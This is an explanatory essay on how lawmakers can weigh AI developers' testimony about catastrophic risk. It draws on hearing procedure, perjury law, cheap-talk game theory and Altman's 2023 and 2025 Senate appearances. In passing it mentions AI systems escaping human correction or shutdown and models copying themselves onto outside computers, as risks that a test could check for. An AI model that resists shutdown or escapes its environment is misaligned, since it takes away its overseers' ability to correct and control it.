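# What AI developers' testimony teaches lawmakers and the public about catastrophic risk

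## How legislative hearings gather information

Since 2023, executives and researchers from the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have publicly told legislatures that their own technology could cause a catastrophe. These companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are usually called developers. They train general-purpose AI models, and those among the most capable of their time are called frontier models. Testimony is the written or spoken statement a witness gives a legislative body for its record, together with the witness's answers to members' questions.

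Lawmakers need AI developers' testimony because they have to decide about dangers they cannot observe. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, including human extinction. Such harm could come from misuse, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon or attack the computer systems behind power grids and hospitals. It could also come from loss of control, if AI systems pursued aims that nobody intended and people could no longer correct them or shut them down. Lawmakers cannot count AI catastrophes the way they count car crashes, so they have to rely on earlier signs, such as how models behave in tests and what has already gone wrong on a small scale.

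Developers hold most of that evidence. A developer knows how its models scored on tests of dangerous abilities, including the tests it chose not to publish. It knows about incidents inside the company that no outsider saw. It has unreleased models, so its staff may be working with abilities that lawmakers will not hear about for months. It also knows what it plans to train next, how much it plans to spend on safety, and what would make it delay a release. This information advantage is large on facts about the company's own systems but much smaller on the question lawmakers tend to ask first, which is how likely a catastrophe is. Developers, like lawmakers, have no past catastrophes from which to estimate that likelihood.

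### A congressional hearing, step by step

People can testify before a US Senate committee only if it invites them. According to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a pair of guides from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, committee aides look for candidates and often interview them before the chair sends a formal letter of invitation. Committees generally try to hear a range of views, but they may also invite people who all hold the same one. If most of a committee's minority-party members ask, they can call their own witnesses on at least one day of the hearing. They seldom use this rule formally because the two parties usually agree on the witness list.

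Most people invited to testify accept, since a hearing is a good place to publicize their views. A committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear or hand over documents, to those who refuse, but it does so mostly in investigations. Chief executives who testify willingly about AI policy are therefore typical congressional witnesses, and committee staff have often gone over the procedure with them beforehand.

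Witnesses before most Senate committees file a written statement at least a day before the hearing, and many committees ask for it one to three days before. At the hearing, witnesses give a short spoken summary. Staff use the written statement to draft questions for members, and they have a few days at most to check any technical claims in it.

Committee members then question the witnesses. In the House of Representatives, every committee member may question each witness for five minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). The Senate has no chamber-wide rule, though several of its committees use the same limit. Members often take turns by party and seniority, or by order of arrival. A member who asks how a model behaved in a safety test may need all five minutes to establish what the test was, and the next member may ask about jobs instead.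 House committees can set aside up to an hour for extended questioning, split equally between the parties, and can let their professional staff ask questions. Senators also often send further questions in writing after the hearing, which lets witnesses provide figures and details they could not give from memory.

Few witnesses at hearings on legislation take an oath; the Congressional Research Service notes that sworn testimony is more common in investigations and confirmation hearings. Its report *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) explains that Section 1001 of the federal criminal code can punish false statements to Congress whether or not the speaker was under oath, with up to five years in prison, the same maximum as for perjury. The statute covers a committee's "investigations and reviews", and the Levin Center, which studies and teaches legislative oversight, points out that in such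 inquiries even a false statement in a phone call or an email to congressional staff can violate it.

These penalties have gaps that matter for testimony about AI. Prosecutors must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false and meant to deceive, and that the statement was capable of influencing the decision at hand. In *Bronston v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if the witness meant it to mislead. An answer to a fundamentally ambiguous question cannot support a conviction for false statement. Concealing a fact is an offense only for someone with a legal duty to disclose it, so a developer can ordinarily leave out an incident that nobody asks about.

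The law therefore works best on questions about past facts, such as whether and when a company ran a particular test. It is much harder to apply to forecasts. An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, or at nearly zero, is giving an opinion, and a prosecutor could not easily prove that it was a lie. An unsworn forecast comes close to what economists call cheap talk, a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and the listener cannot check.

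Under the House's "truth in testimony" rule, as it stood in 2015, a witness from outside government had to list federal grants and contracts from the current and two previous fiscal years. Members can see from this list whether a witness depends on public money, but not how a proposed law would affect the witness's company, which is likely to be by far the bigger interest for an AI developer.

Senate committees must put a transcript or recording of an open hearing online within 21 business days. They usually also publish the written statements and follow-up answers, sometimes with letters from people who did not testify. In the House, witnesses may correct grammar and technical errors in the transcript but may not change the substance. Years later, anyone can compare what an executive told Congress with what the company then did, whereas private meetings between lobbyists and lawmakers leave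 no comparable record.

### Select committees and city councils

In the British House of Commons, select committees do comparable work. These cross-party groups of members of Parliament examine government policy and run inquiries that can last for months. The House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022) describes the usual process. The committee publishes its questions, and anyone may send in written evidence. Members often pick witnesses for the public sessions from those submissions, so someone unknown to Parliament can be invited to testify after sending in useful evidence. At the end, the committee normally publishes a report with recommendations, and the government is expected to reply within two months. A congressional hearing need not lead to a report or a response from the executive branch.

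The sessions also differ in that committees generally prefer to skip opening statements and start with questions, which removes the part of a hearing that a witness controls most. Committees can stay on a point for longer, which is hard to do in five-minute turns. When ministers appeared in July 2026 before the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) inquiry, the chair opened by asking one minister, Kanishka Narayan, eight numbered questions in a row, many of which followed up on the previous answer.

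British committees are weaker when a witness will not cooperate. They can summon people and put them under oath, but they rarely do either. Knowingly misleading a committee is contempt of Parliament, which the House itself judges. The Hansard Society's *Will they come when you do call for them?* describes one slow case. After an inquiry into phone hacking at Rupert Murdoch's newspapers, a committee accused three witnesses of misleading it. The Commons referred the matter for investigation in May 2012 and formally admonished two of them in October 2016. The Solicitors Journal's *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal* notes that the power to fine or imprison people for contempt is theoretical. The Commons Privileges Committee has proposed a statutory summons, with up to six months in prison for anyone who defies it.

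In Britain, parliamentary privilege prevents anyone from using evidence given formally to a committee as the basis for a lawsuit or prosecution, unless the witness lied under oath. This protection could matter to a current or former employee of an AI developer who has something awkward to report.

City council hearings are smaller and more open to the public. In New York, council committees can subpoena witnesses and put them under oath, but they also hear members of the public who sign up, usually for two or three minutes each. An AI executive may testify at the same hearing as teachers, tenants and software engineers. The federal false-statement law covers only matters before the federal government, so state law applies to a witness who lies to a council. Councils also have fewer technical staff than Congress and far less power over a company that trains its models elsewhere.

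### What committees want from a hearing

Officially, congressional committees hold hearings to gather views on legislation, oversee agencies, investigate events and, in the Senate, consider nominations. Political scientists have long suspected that learning is not the main point. One essay, *Reclaiming the congressional hearing*, argues that the overarching purpose of every type of hearing is to advance the majority party's political and policy goals. Ban, Park and You (2025), in *How Congress Gathers Information*, take a middle position. Members of Congress want to win, but they also have to write laws that work. How much they want to learn depends on which of these matters more to them at the time, so a committee that has no bill to defend yet is freer to listen.

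In their influential paper *Information and Congressional Hearings*, Daniel Diermeier and Timothy Feddersen (1998) used a formal model to show how hearings can inform the other members of the chamber, who vote on the bill but did not spend months on the subject. Scholars had thought that hearings carry little information because committee members often do not look persuaded by anything they hear. The model assumes that a hearing uses some of the committee's resources and has at least some tendency to bring out the truth. Under those conditions, even a committee with extreme views can pass useful information to the full chamber. The decision to hold a hearing is itself informative, since a committee that expected the evidence to go against it would have less reason to hold one.

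The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, which is doubtful for catastrophic AI risk. A hearing may reveal little if only the witnesses know the facts and nobody else in the room can tell a frank answer from a guarded one. *Hearings on the Hill*, by Ban, Park and You, opens with the example of a Senate committee hearing early in the coronavirus pandemic. The chairman thought most Americans were at low risk, but he still called four witnesses to inform the committee. In an epidemic, a committee can turn to government scientists who have seen the data, whereas the people who have seen the data on an unreleased AI model mostly work for its developer.

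Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) examined close to 22,000 committee hearings from 1971 to 2010 and found that the quality of information fell quickly on some issues and much less on others. LegBranch's *Evaluating Congress's information processing capacity* also reports differences between issues. At least three quarters of hearings on defense, agriculture, environment and energy were exploratory, meaning they were used more to explore a question than to argue for an answer. On education and commerce, the figure was about 55 percent. Science and technology was one of the few areas where hearings built around a fixed position became less common over time, which is mildly encouraging for AI.

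Confrontation in hearings may do less harm than it seems to. In *Information and Confrontation in Legislative Oversight*, Eldes, Fong and Lowande had congressional staff rate exchanges between legislators and witnesses separately for how confrontational they were and how much they revealed. Members of the president's party were less confrontational but got neither more nor less information from witnesses. The hearings were about government agencies, so the result may not apply to company executives.

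### Which witnesses supply analysis

*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2022) covers the largest body of data on witnesses, with 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. Federal officials made up about a quarter of the witnesses, corporations about 9 percent, and universities and think tanks about 8 percent. Congress now hears from roughly a fifth as many people as it did at the peak in the late 1970s.

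Ban and colleagues studied which witnesses give analytical information, meaning claims about a policy that could in principle be proved wrong, rather than anecdotes and personal experience. They measured what share of each witness's words in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016 came from a list of analytical keywords. Federal officials and researchers scored highest, while ordinary citizens and religious representatives scored lowest. The average witness spoke about 1,923 words, and an official used only about 32 more of the keywords than a citizen did.

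The measure is also crude. The appendix, *Supporting Information for How Are Politicians Informed?*, lists the 134 word stems, among them "risk", "test", "predict" and "technolog". Scores on 100 sample paragraphs correlated at 0.6 with the judgments of two trained assistants, which is reasonable for describing broad groups. But in one of the highest-scoring statements in the collection, a witness was only asking whether a questioner meant "higher costs overall". An AI executive who talks fluently about risks and tests would score well whether or not the claims were true.

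The findings on who gets invited, and when, are more reliable because they require only a count of witnesses by type. House committees invite more officials, researchers and corporations when they are not considering a bill, and more labor unions, trade associations and membership groups when they are. Ban and colleagues read this as a shift from learning about a subject to testing the politics of a particular bill. Companies therefore tend to testify early, while members are still forming a view of the problem. When the president and the House majority come from different parties, the share of officials among witnesses falls by 2.6 percentage points and the share of researchers rises by about 2.

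Congress's own expertise affects whom it hears from outside. Until 1995 it had an Office of Technology Assessment, whose staff advised it on science and technology. A new Republican majority in the House then abolished the office. In the two House committees that had used it most, the share of researchers among witnesses fell by at least 24 percent relative to other committees. Ban and colleagues suggest that cuts to committee staff in the same year were part of the reason, since finding the right scientist and preparing a hearing takes people who know the field.

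Congress had never rebuilt that office when it took up AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach, a sharp critic of that industry, worries that its witnesses shape how legislators understand the technology before anyone drafts a rule. This could lead to regulatory capture, a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers, but the number of industry witnesses cannot show that capture happened. The subcommittee may have called so many people from the industry because they knew the most or because they were the easiest experts to find, and the industry's information advantage makes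 it hard to tell which.

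## When a warning from an interested witness counts as evidence

When a chief executive warns lawmakers of catastrophe, they know that the executive's company stands to gain or lose money from what the legislature does next. That is a reason to discount the warning, though not necessarily to ignore it. Economists have worked out how much a listener can learn from a better-informed speaker with different aims. It depends mainly on how far apart their aims are and what the speaker stands to lose by misleading the listener.

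### A developer with a known bias

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk. In the model, a sender has information that a receiver lacks. The sender sends a message that has no direct effect on either of them, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects both.

In a hearing, the sender is a developer and the receiver is a lawmaker. Suppose the right strictness of AI regulation is a number *t* between 0 (no rules) and 1 (the strictest rules anyone is considering). The developer knows *t*, but to the lawmaker every value is equally likely. The lawmaker wants a rule equal to *t*. The developer wants a laxer one, *t* − *b*, where *b* is its bias, and the lawmaker knows *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rule and the rule it wanted, so one large error is worse than several small ones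 that add up to the same total.

Full honesty cannot last under these conditions. If the lawmaker believed every report, the developer would report *t* − *b* and get exactly the rule it wanted. The lawmaker would expect this and stop taking the reports literally. It is also always possible that the testimony conveys no information, an outcome game theorists call babbling. If the lawmaker ignores the developer, the developer has no reason to say anything meaningful, and the lawmaker is then right not to listen.

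Vague messages can still convey information, however. Sobel and Crawford showed that the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in one of the proofs, but the theorem holds.) The maximum number of intervals is the largest whole number *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

With a bias of 0.1, the formula gives 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so the developer has only two distinguishable messages, roughly "light rules will do" and "we need strict rules". The dividing line falls at 0.7. A lawmaker who hears "light" knows that *t* is between 0 and 0.7 and picks the middle, 0.35. A lawmaker who hears "strict" picks 0.85. If *t* is exactly 0.7, the developer wants a rule of 0.6, halfway between those two, so it does not mind which message it sends. It prefers to say "light" below 0.7 and "strict" above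 it, so it never gains by lying. If the line were at 0.5, the rules would be 0.25 and 0.75, and a developer who knew that *t* was 0.55 would want 0.45 and would falsely say "light".

Without any testimony, the lawmaker's best choice is 0.5, and the average squared error is 0.083. The two vague messages reduce that error to 0.031. A witness with a substantial bias can therefore remove more than 60 percent of the error if the lawmaker knows the bias. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the witness conveys no information.

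| Developer's bias (*b*) | Distinguishable messages | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.083 |

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare shows that the intervals are unequal. Each is longer than its neighbor by 4*b*, and the longest is on the side the sender favors. In the example, a plea for light rules is consistent with anything from 0 to 0.7, so lawmakers learn little from it. A call for strict rules narrows the range to between 0.7 and 1. A developer known to want light regulation is therefore most informative when it asks for strict rules.

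The developer does not gain from its bias either. The lawmaker allows for it, so the average rule is still 0.5, as it would be with full honesty. The developer's vagueness also causes errors that hurt the developer itself, raising its average loss to 0.041, compared with 0.010 if it could report *t* truthfully and have the lawmaker believe it. A developer that does not yet know what its tests will show would therefore do better to let outsiders check its reports.

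### When the direction of the bias is unclear

Lawmakers who hear an AI developer warn of catastrophe may not even know which way the witness is biased. The developer may be sincerely worried. It may also be advertising, since a product that could threaten civilization sounds powerful. Or it may be seeking rules that it can afford to follow and its rivals cannot. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, could have had any of these motives when he asked senators in 2023 to require developers to get a government license before training or releasing certain models.

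*An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken, 2003) studies a similar problem, in which investors do not know whether a stock analyst is honest or has a reason to mislead them. Any doubt about the analyst's incentives prevents investors from learning everything the analyst knows. Under certain conditions honest analysts can still credibly report bad news, but never good news, because a conflicted analyst would report good news too. If lawmakers suspected AI developers only of playing down danger, the developers' warnings would be credible under similar conditions, but their reassurances would not. But a developer may also gain from sounding the alarm, which makes its warnings less credible.

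Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much a developer's warning should change a lawmaker's estimate of the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lawmaker thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is high, and that the developer would issue a warning 80 percent of the time if the risk is high and 60 percent of the time if it is low. In 1,000 such situations, the developer would warn in 80 of the 100 where the risk is high and 540 of the 900 where it is low. The risk is high in 80 of those 620 cases, so a lawmaker who hears a warning should raise the estimate from 10 percent to about 13 percent.

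Mixed motives among developers could produce these probabilities. For example, six in ten might warn whatever they know, two might warn only when the risk is high, and two might never warn. Most warnings would then come from the six who warn regardless, so a warning would be only weak evidence that the risk is high.

Now suppose the developer makes an admission against its commercial interest, for example that its newest model gave dangerous help in a weapons test and that the company has delayed a profitable release. Suppose also that the probability of such an admission is 0.5 if the risk is high and 0.1 if it is low. The same 1,000 situations then produce 50 correct admissions and 90 mistaken or misleading ones, so the estimated probability that the risk is high rises to about 36 percent. Even when the risk is high, developers make this admission less often than they issue a warning. The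 admission is still better evidence because it is five times as likely when the risk is high as when it is low, while a warning is only 1.33 times as likely.

Lawmakers have to guess how likely developers would be to warn if the risk were high and if it were low, because no hearing supplies these probabilities. A lawmaker who thinks developers warn equally often whatever the risk should not change their estimate of the risk when they hear a warning. Two members can hear the same testimony and reasonably reach different conclusions about the risk because they disagree about the company's motives.

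### Statements against interest

Courts have long treated a statement against interest as more believable because it could harm the speaker. They normally refuse secondhand reports of what an absent person said, but the *Federal Rules of Evidence* make an exception for a statement so contrary to the speaker's financial interests, or so likely to expose the speaker to legal liability, that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. The rule's drafters, quoted in a report published by New Jersey Courts, assumed that people do not say damaging things about themselves "unless satisfied for good reasons that they are true".

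The extra credibility of a self-damaging statement does not extend to the speaker's other claims. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court majority reasoned that a self-serving remark does not become more plausible by appearing next to a self-damaging one. Developers' testimony often mixes the two. An executive may admit that a model behaved dangerously in a test, then add that the company has fixed the problem and that its competitors are less careful. Lawmakers have good reason to believe the admission, but they need separate evidence for the other two claims.

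It is less clear whether a general warning about AI harms the developer that gives it. Fortune (2026) reported a growing public backlash against AI, fed by warnings about jobs, electricity bills and harm to children. In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a firebomb at the gate of Altman's home, and the authorities found a manifesto in which he warned that AI would cause human extinction. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees that the public has a negative view of AI, but in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) he blames a decades-old distrust of companies and governments and says warnings from AI leaders are not the main cause. If he is right, warnings harm developers less than the backlash suggests. Any backlash also affects the whole industry, while a company that seems candid or powerful keeps most of the benefit.

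A message is most informative when sending it hurts a misleading speaker more than an honest one. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models a situation in which every kind of speaker, trustworthy or not, wants the listener to cooperate. Messages with no downside for the speaker then reveal nothing, but messages become partly informative when sending them hurts one kind of speaker even slightly more than another. Every AI developer wants lawmakers to trust it, so a plain assurance that it takes safety seriously tells them almost nothing. An offer to let inspectors in tells them more, because a careless company has more to fear from an inspection than a careful one.

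In a 2023 brief for CSET, a technology policy research center at Georgetown University, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner describe four ways to make a signal costly. A company can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink money upfront into something like testing facilities, or accept later costs, such as continuing verification. It can also make an investment that may pay for itself over time, such as work on models whose reasoning is easier to interpret. Testimony alone can only provide the first kind of signal, and only if the promise is specific enough for someone to notice when the company breaks it. A promise to publish test results before release is specific enough, unlike a general statement that the company is committed to safety.

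### Checkable details and penalties for lying

Even a self-serving statement can be good evidence if lawmakers can check it. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an older model of verifiable disclosure, in which speakers can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. In that model, silence can also be revealing. Suppose lawmakers know that every developer has run a certain safety test. The company with the best score will publish it. The company with the next best score will then publish too, so that nobody takes it for one of the worst, and so on until only the company with the worst score has no reason to publish.

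This reasoning fails if lawmakers do not know that the test exists, because then they cannot tell a company with a bad result from one with no result. At a hearing, they can ask "Which tests did you run on this model, and on what dates?" so that they know which results to request.

Checking also requires access to companies' information. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that drug companies must let inspectors into their factories and tax authorities can demand financial records, but governments have not yet settled what AI companies must do, and therefore what information governments have a right to see. If governments have no such right, AI companies may have considerable room to manipulate what they share, much as financial firms tend to game regulators' stress tests.

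Kartik models speakers who can lie but are worse off if they do, a case between talk with no penalty for lying and fully verified statements. Penalties for false statements to Congress put witnesses in this position, though mainly when they answer questions about past events. The penalties can also make a witness say less, since "I do not recall" is much harder to disprove than a false date.

Repeated meetings may also help. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) analyzes a sender and a receiver who interact repeatedly. The sender can then be truthful while the receiver chooses a compromise between what each of them wants, and the receiver can still benefit even when the sender's bias is very large. The leaders of the big AI companies testify repeatedly, so they have a reputation to protect. That gives them more reason to be accurate about some claims than others. Lawmakers may find out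 within months whether a company ran the tests it promised, but they may never find out whether it was right to put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent.

### Calling more than one witness

Adding witnesses who all lean the same way may not help. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) extends the cheap-talk model to two experts who both know the truth and speak in turn, each aware of the other. In one example, both experts want a higher number than the decision maker does, one by 1/40 and the other by 1/9. If the decision maker consults only the less biased expert, the average squared error is 0.0083. If the decision maker relies on both, the error is at best 0.0247, about three times as large, because the less biased expert becomes vaguer in response to the other.

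A panel of several developers who all make the same case is therefore weaker evidence than its size might lead lawmakers to think. It can still be useful, because each company knows things about its own systems that the others do not. Krishna and Morgan deliberately excluded this benefit from their model by assuming that both experts know everything relevant.

Witnesses with opposed interests are far more useful. In the earlier example, the developer has a bias of 0.1 toward laxer rules. Now a campaigner, who also knows *t* but wants rules stricter than *t*, proposes a rule first. The developer can accept it or ask for a cut, and the lawmaker grants only cuts of at least 0.2. Suppose *t* is 0.6, so the developer wants 0.5. If the campaigner proposes 0.6, the developer gains nothing by objecting, since a cut to 0.4 would be just as far from 0.5. If the campaigner exaggerates and proposes 0.65,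 the developer asks for 0.45 and gets it, which the campaigner likes less than 0.6. The campaigner therefore does best by truthfully proposing *t*.

In this arrangement the lawmaker learns *t* exactly whenever it is above 0.2. Below that, a large enough cut is impossible, so the lawmaker learns only that *t* is low. The average squared error falls from 0.031 with the developer alone to 0.0007. How extreme the campaigner is doesn't matter, as long as the developer's bias is below 0.5. The method works even for a developer with a bias of 0.3, whose testimony alone would convey nothing. But if both witnesses have biases of 0.5 or more, the lawmaker learns nothing from either.

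Krishna and Morgan (2001) add that opposed experts can reveal everything they know if they can rebut each other. Congressional hearings offer few chances for this because witnesses answer members, not one another. A member can get some of the benefit by asking one witness what is wrong with another's claim.

It is harder to find an opponent who knows what the developer knows. The best candidates are insider witnesses (current or former employees who speak for themselves, not the company) and outside evaluators (organizations that test a developer's models or review its conduct).

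Lawmakers can also test a witness's account by questioning someone else from the same company separately. In December 2026, two House committees questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, behind closed doors about smuggled AI chips, and questioned its general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. According to KIOS's *WATCH LIVE* (2026), lawmakers said that Teter contradicted Huang and told them that an executive at a customer under investigation had asked Huang for a job at Nvidia, which Huang had not mentioned.

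*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) finds that adding a witness can make the others more or less open, depending on how the costs of disclosure are structured, even when nobody knows which way each speaker is biased. *Fake Experts* (Lahr and Winkelmann, 2019) studies a panel on which some members share the listener's aims and others push the same line whatever the truth is. The listener wants to give the most weight to the best-informed members but has to limit the influence of the insincere ones. This trade-off is severe with AI because the best-informed witnesses usually work for the developers.

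### Sincere mistakes and other motives

In the basic models, the witness knows the truth, and the only question is whether he or she will tell it. A witness on catastrophic risk may not know the truth. Personal sacrifices, oaths and cross-examination mostly test whether witnesses believe what they say. A researcher who gives up a large salary to warn the public has shown that the worry is sincere, but may still be wrong about the danger, and so may an executive who sincerely thinks the danger is small.

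A group of witnesses can also share a mistake. People who think advanced AI is dangerous may be more likely to take jobs in AI safety, and colleagues who read the same papers and talk every day tend to reach similar conclusions. Agreement among ten such witnesses is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who formed their views independently. Lawmakers can partly correct for this by asking each witness what observations led to their belief. A test result that others can repeat is useful even if the witness draws the wrong conclusion from it.

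The models also assume that the listener wants only to make the right decision, but committees usually have other aims too. When Huang appeared in public before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, the senators reached conclusions before hearing his answers. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the chairman, Tim Scott, declaring in his opening statement that someone had put national security in jeopardy. The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, said the main question was how Huang had spent years raising profits at the country's expense.

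The hearing still produced information. Huang had said in a November 2025 interview that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Under oath, he conceded that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). But he said he could not recall when he learned that Nvidia had stopped selling to the customer at the center of the affair.

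## Sam Altman's Senate testimony in 2023 and 2025

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval in advance would be disastrous. In September 2026 his company, OpenAI, asked Congress for mandatory safety rules, but not licenses. Lawmakers can compare each of these positions with who was listening and what OpenAI stood to gain or lose.

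### The Judiciary hearing of May 2023

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee invited Altman to testify on May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT. The subcommittee's chair, Democrat Richard Blumenthal, planned a series of hearings to write rules for AI. Its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, called this one a first step "towards understanding what Congress should do" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). The senators had no bill to defend yet, and Ban and colleagues would expect members to be most open to learning at that stage.

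The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that conditions were good in other ways too. The committee customarily swears in its witnesses. Each senator had seven minutes for questions, and the hearing lasted almost three hours. Altman testified beside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the industry. Marcus had signed an open letter asking developers to pause for six months the training of any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest.

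Altman had also spoken to lawmakers outside the hearing. He had dinner with a group of them the evening before, and both Blumenthal and Senator Cory Booker mentioned private conversations with him. Toward the end of the hearing, Blumenthal said he knew from those conversations that Altman cared "deeply and intensely" about the dangers of more capable systems. The transcript does not include what Altman said to convince him.

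In his opening statement, Altman was mostly reassuring. He said the benefits of OpenAI's existing tools vastly outweighed the risks, and the company had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. He also said government intervention would be critical for the increasingly powerful models to come. He did not mention extinction or loss of control.

Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman replied about jobs and did not correct him. A few minutes later Marcus, another witness, pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology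 went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He gave no mechanism, probability or date. He said even this much only because Marcus had noticed the omission, which supports the case for putting a knowledgeable critic on the panel.

Altman was more specific about rules than about dangers. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could kill everyone, and to name two or three reforms they would make. Altman proposed:

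- a new agency to license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, with the power to take the license away
- safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers
- audits by independent experts to check that the model meets the standards

Senator Jon Ossoff then asked which models such a law should cover. Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power used in training, but he would prefer one based on what a model can do. He suggested covering models that can manipulate people's beliefs or behavior, or help create novel biological agents. Self-copying and biological agents were the closest he came to describing how a catastrophe might start. These examples gave lawmakers an idea of what to test for, but he did not report how GPT-4 had done on any such test.

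He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), not for what models could do at the time. OpenAI describes AGI as AI that can handle increasingly complex problems at a human level in many fields, and he said getting there might take a long time. This made the proposal easy for OpenAI to support, since it would not need licenses for the products it was then selling. His sworn answer to Hawley about a pause was easier to check. He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months.

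Marcus wanted earlier and broader controls than Altman did. He proposed a safety review, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines, before any company released a system to 100 million people, and an agency that could recall a product afterward. He also warned that heavy rules could lead to regulatory capture by keeping small companies out. Montgomery's answers showed senators that Altman was not speaking for the whole industry. She wanted to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest, rather than the technology itself. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said she did not think so, though she later agreed with Booker that she could imagine needing one.

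Altman's proposal impressed many senators. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever pleading for regulation. Graham wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licenses, and compared AI to nuclear power plants. Peter Welch said he had concluded that Congress had to create an agency. Hawley was more skeptical. He said agencies usually end up under the control of the companies they regulate, and asked why Congress should not simply let people sue. Blumenthal supported strong rules but warned that companies' scientists would outmatch any agency without enough money and expertise.

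Senators also asked Altman about his own interests, and he told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI and was paid only enough for health insurance. That answer removes one obvious motive, but a chief executive can want his company to succeed without owning shares in it. Marcus, who sat next to Altman, told the senators that Altman's sincerity was apparent in person, but a sincere witness can still be mistaken.

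The senators seem to have understood the proposed remedy better than the danger it was meant to address. Near the end of the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley listed AI's risks as lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behavior and opinions, and damage to elections. The law firm Akin Gump (2023) wrote a memo that day listing similar concerns and including licensing among the remedies. The headline of a press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), mentioned elections and company liability. Marcus remarked during the hearing that there had been hardly any discussion of long-term risk. Altman said it was appropriate to spend most of the time on current risks, but asked the senators to make time for the dangers of more capable systems, which he thought were "maybe not super far" away.

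### The Commerce hearing of May 2025

On May 8, 2025, Altman returned to the Senate to testify before the Commerce Committee. Republicans now controlled the White House and both houses of Congress, and the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, had chosen a different subject, global competition (Fortune, 2025). Cruz opened by saying that America had to beat China. He asked whether the country would follow its own tradition of entrepreneurial freedom or Europe's "command and control policies", and promised a bill to remove barriers to AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025).

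The other witnesses were Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which runs data centers for AI, and Brad Smith of Microsoft, a major partner of OpenAI. All four witnesses led companies that would gain from faster data center construction and wider sales of American AI. The panel had no equivalent of Marcus, so no other witness had a reason to point out when Altman gave a vague or self-serving answer.

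Altman spent much of his opening statement on a story about learning to program in an attic in St. Louis and on the need for more data centers and energy. ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users by then, and OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build AI infrastructure. His longer written statement has one short passage on safety, where he wrote that AGI would not reach its full potential unless it was safe, that its abilities would create "new risk areas", which he did not specify, and that OpenAI therefore had testers attack its models relentlessly.

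None of the first 14 senators to question the panel asked Altman how AI might cause a catastrophe. Tim Sheehy came closest when he joked that he slept better about the killer machines of the *Terminator* films knowing that the four witnesses were in charge. He then asked each of them for five words on how to win the race.

Altman gave his best-known answer when Cruz asked how harmful it would be to create a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman said it would be "disastrous", but his reasons had little to do with approval. He said that AI depends on computing infrastructure, algorithms and data, and that America would lose influence if rules stopped its companies from competing on any of these. He did not explain why a safety review of a few very capable models would stop companies from competing. Smith also warned against requiring approval in advance,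 and Su said she agreed with Altman.

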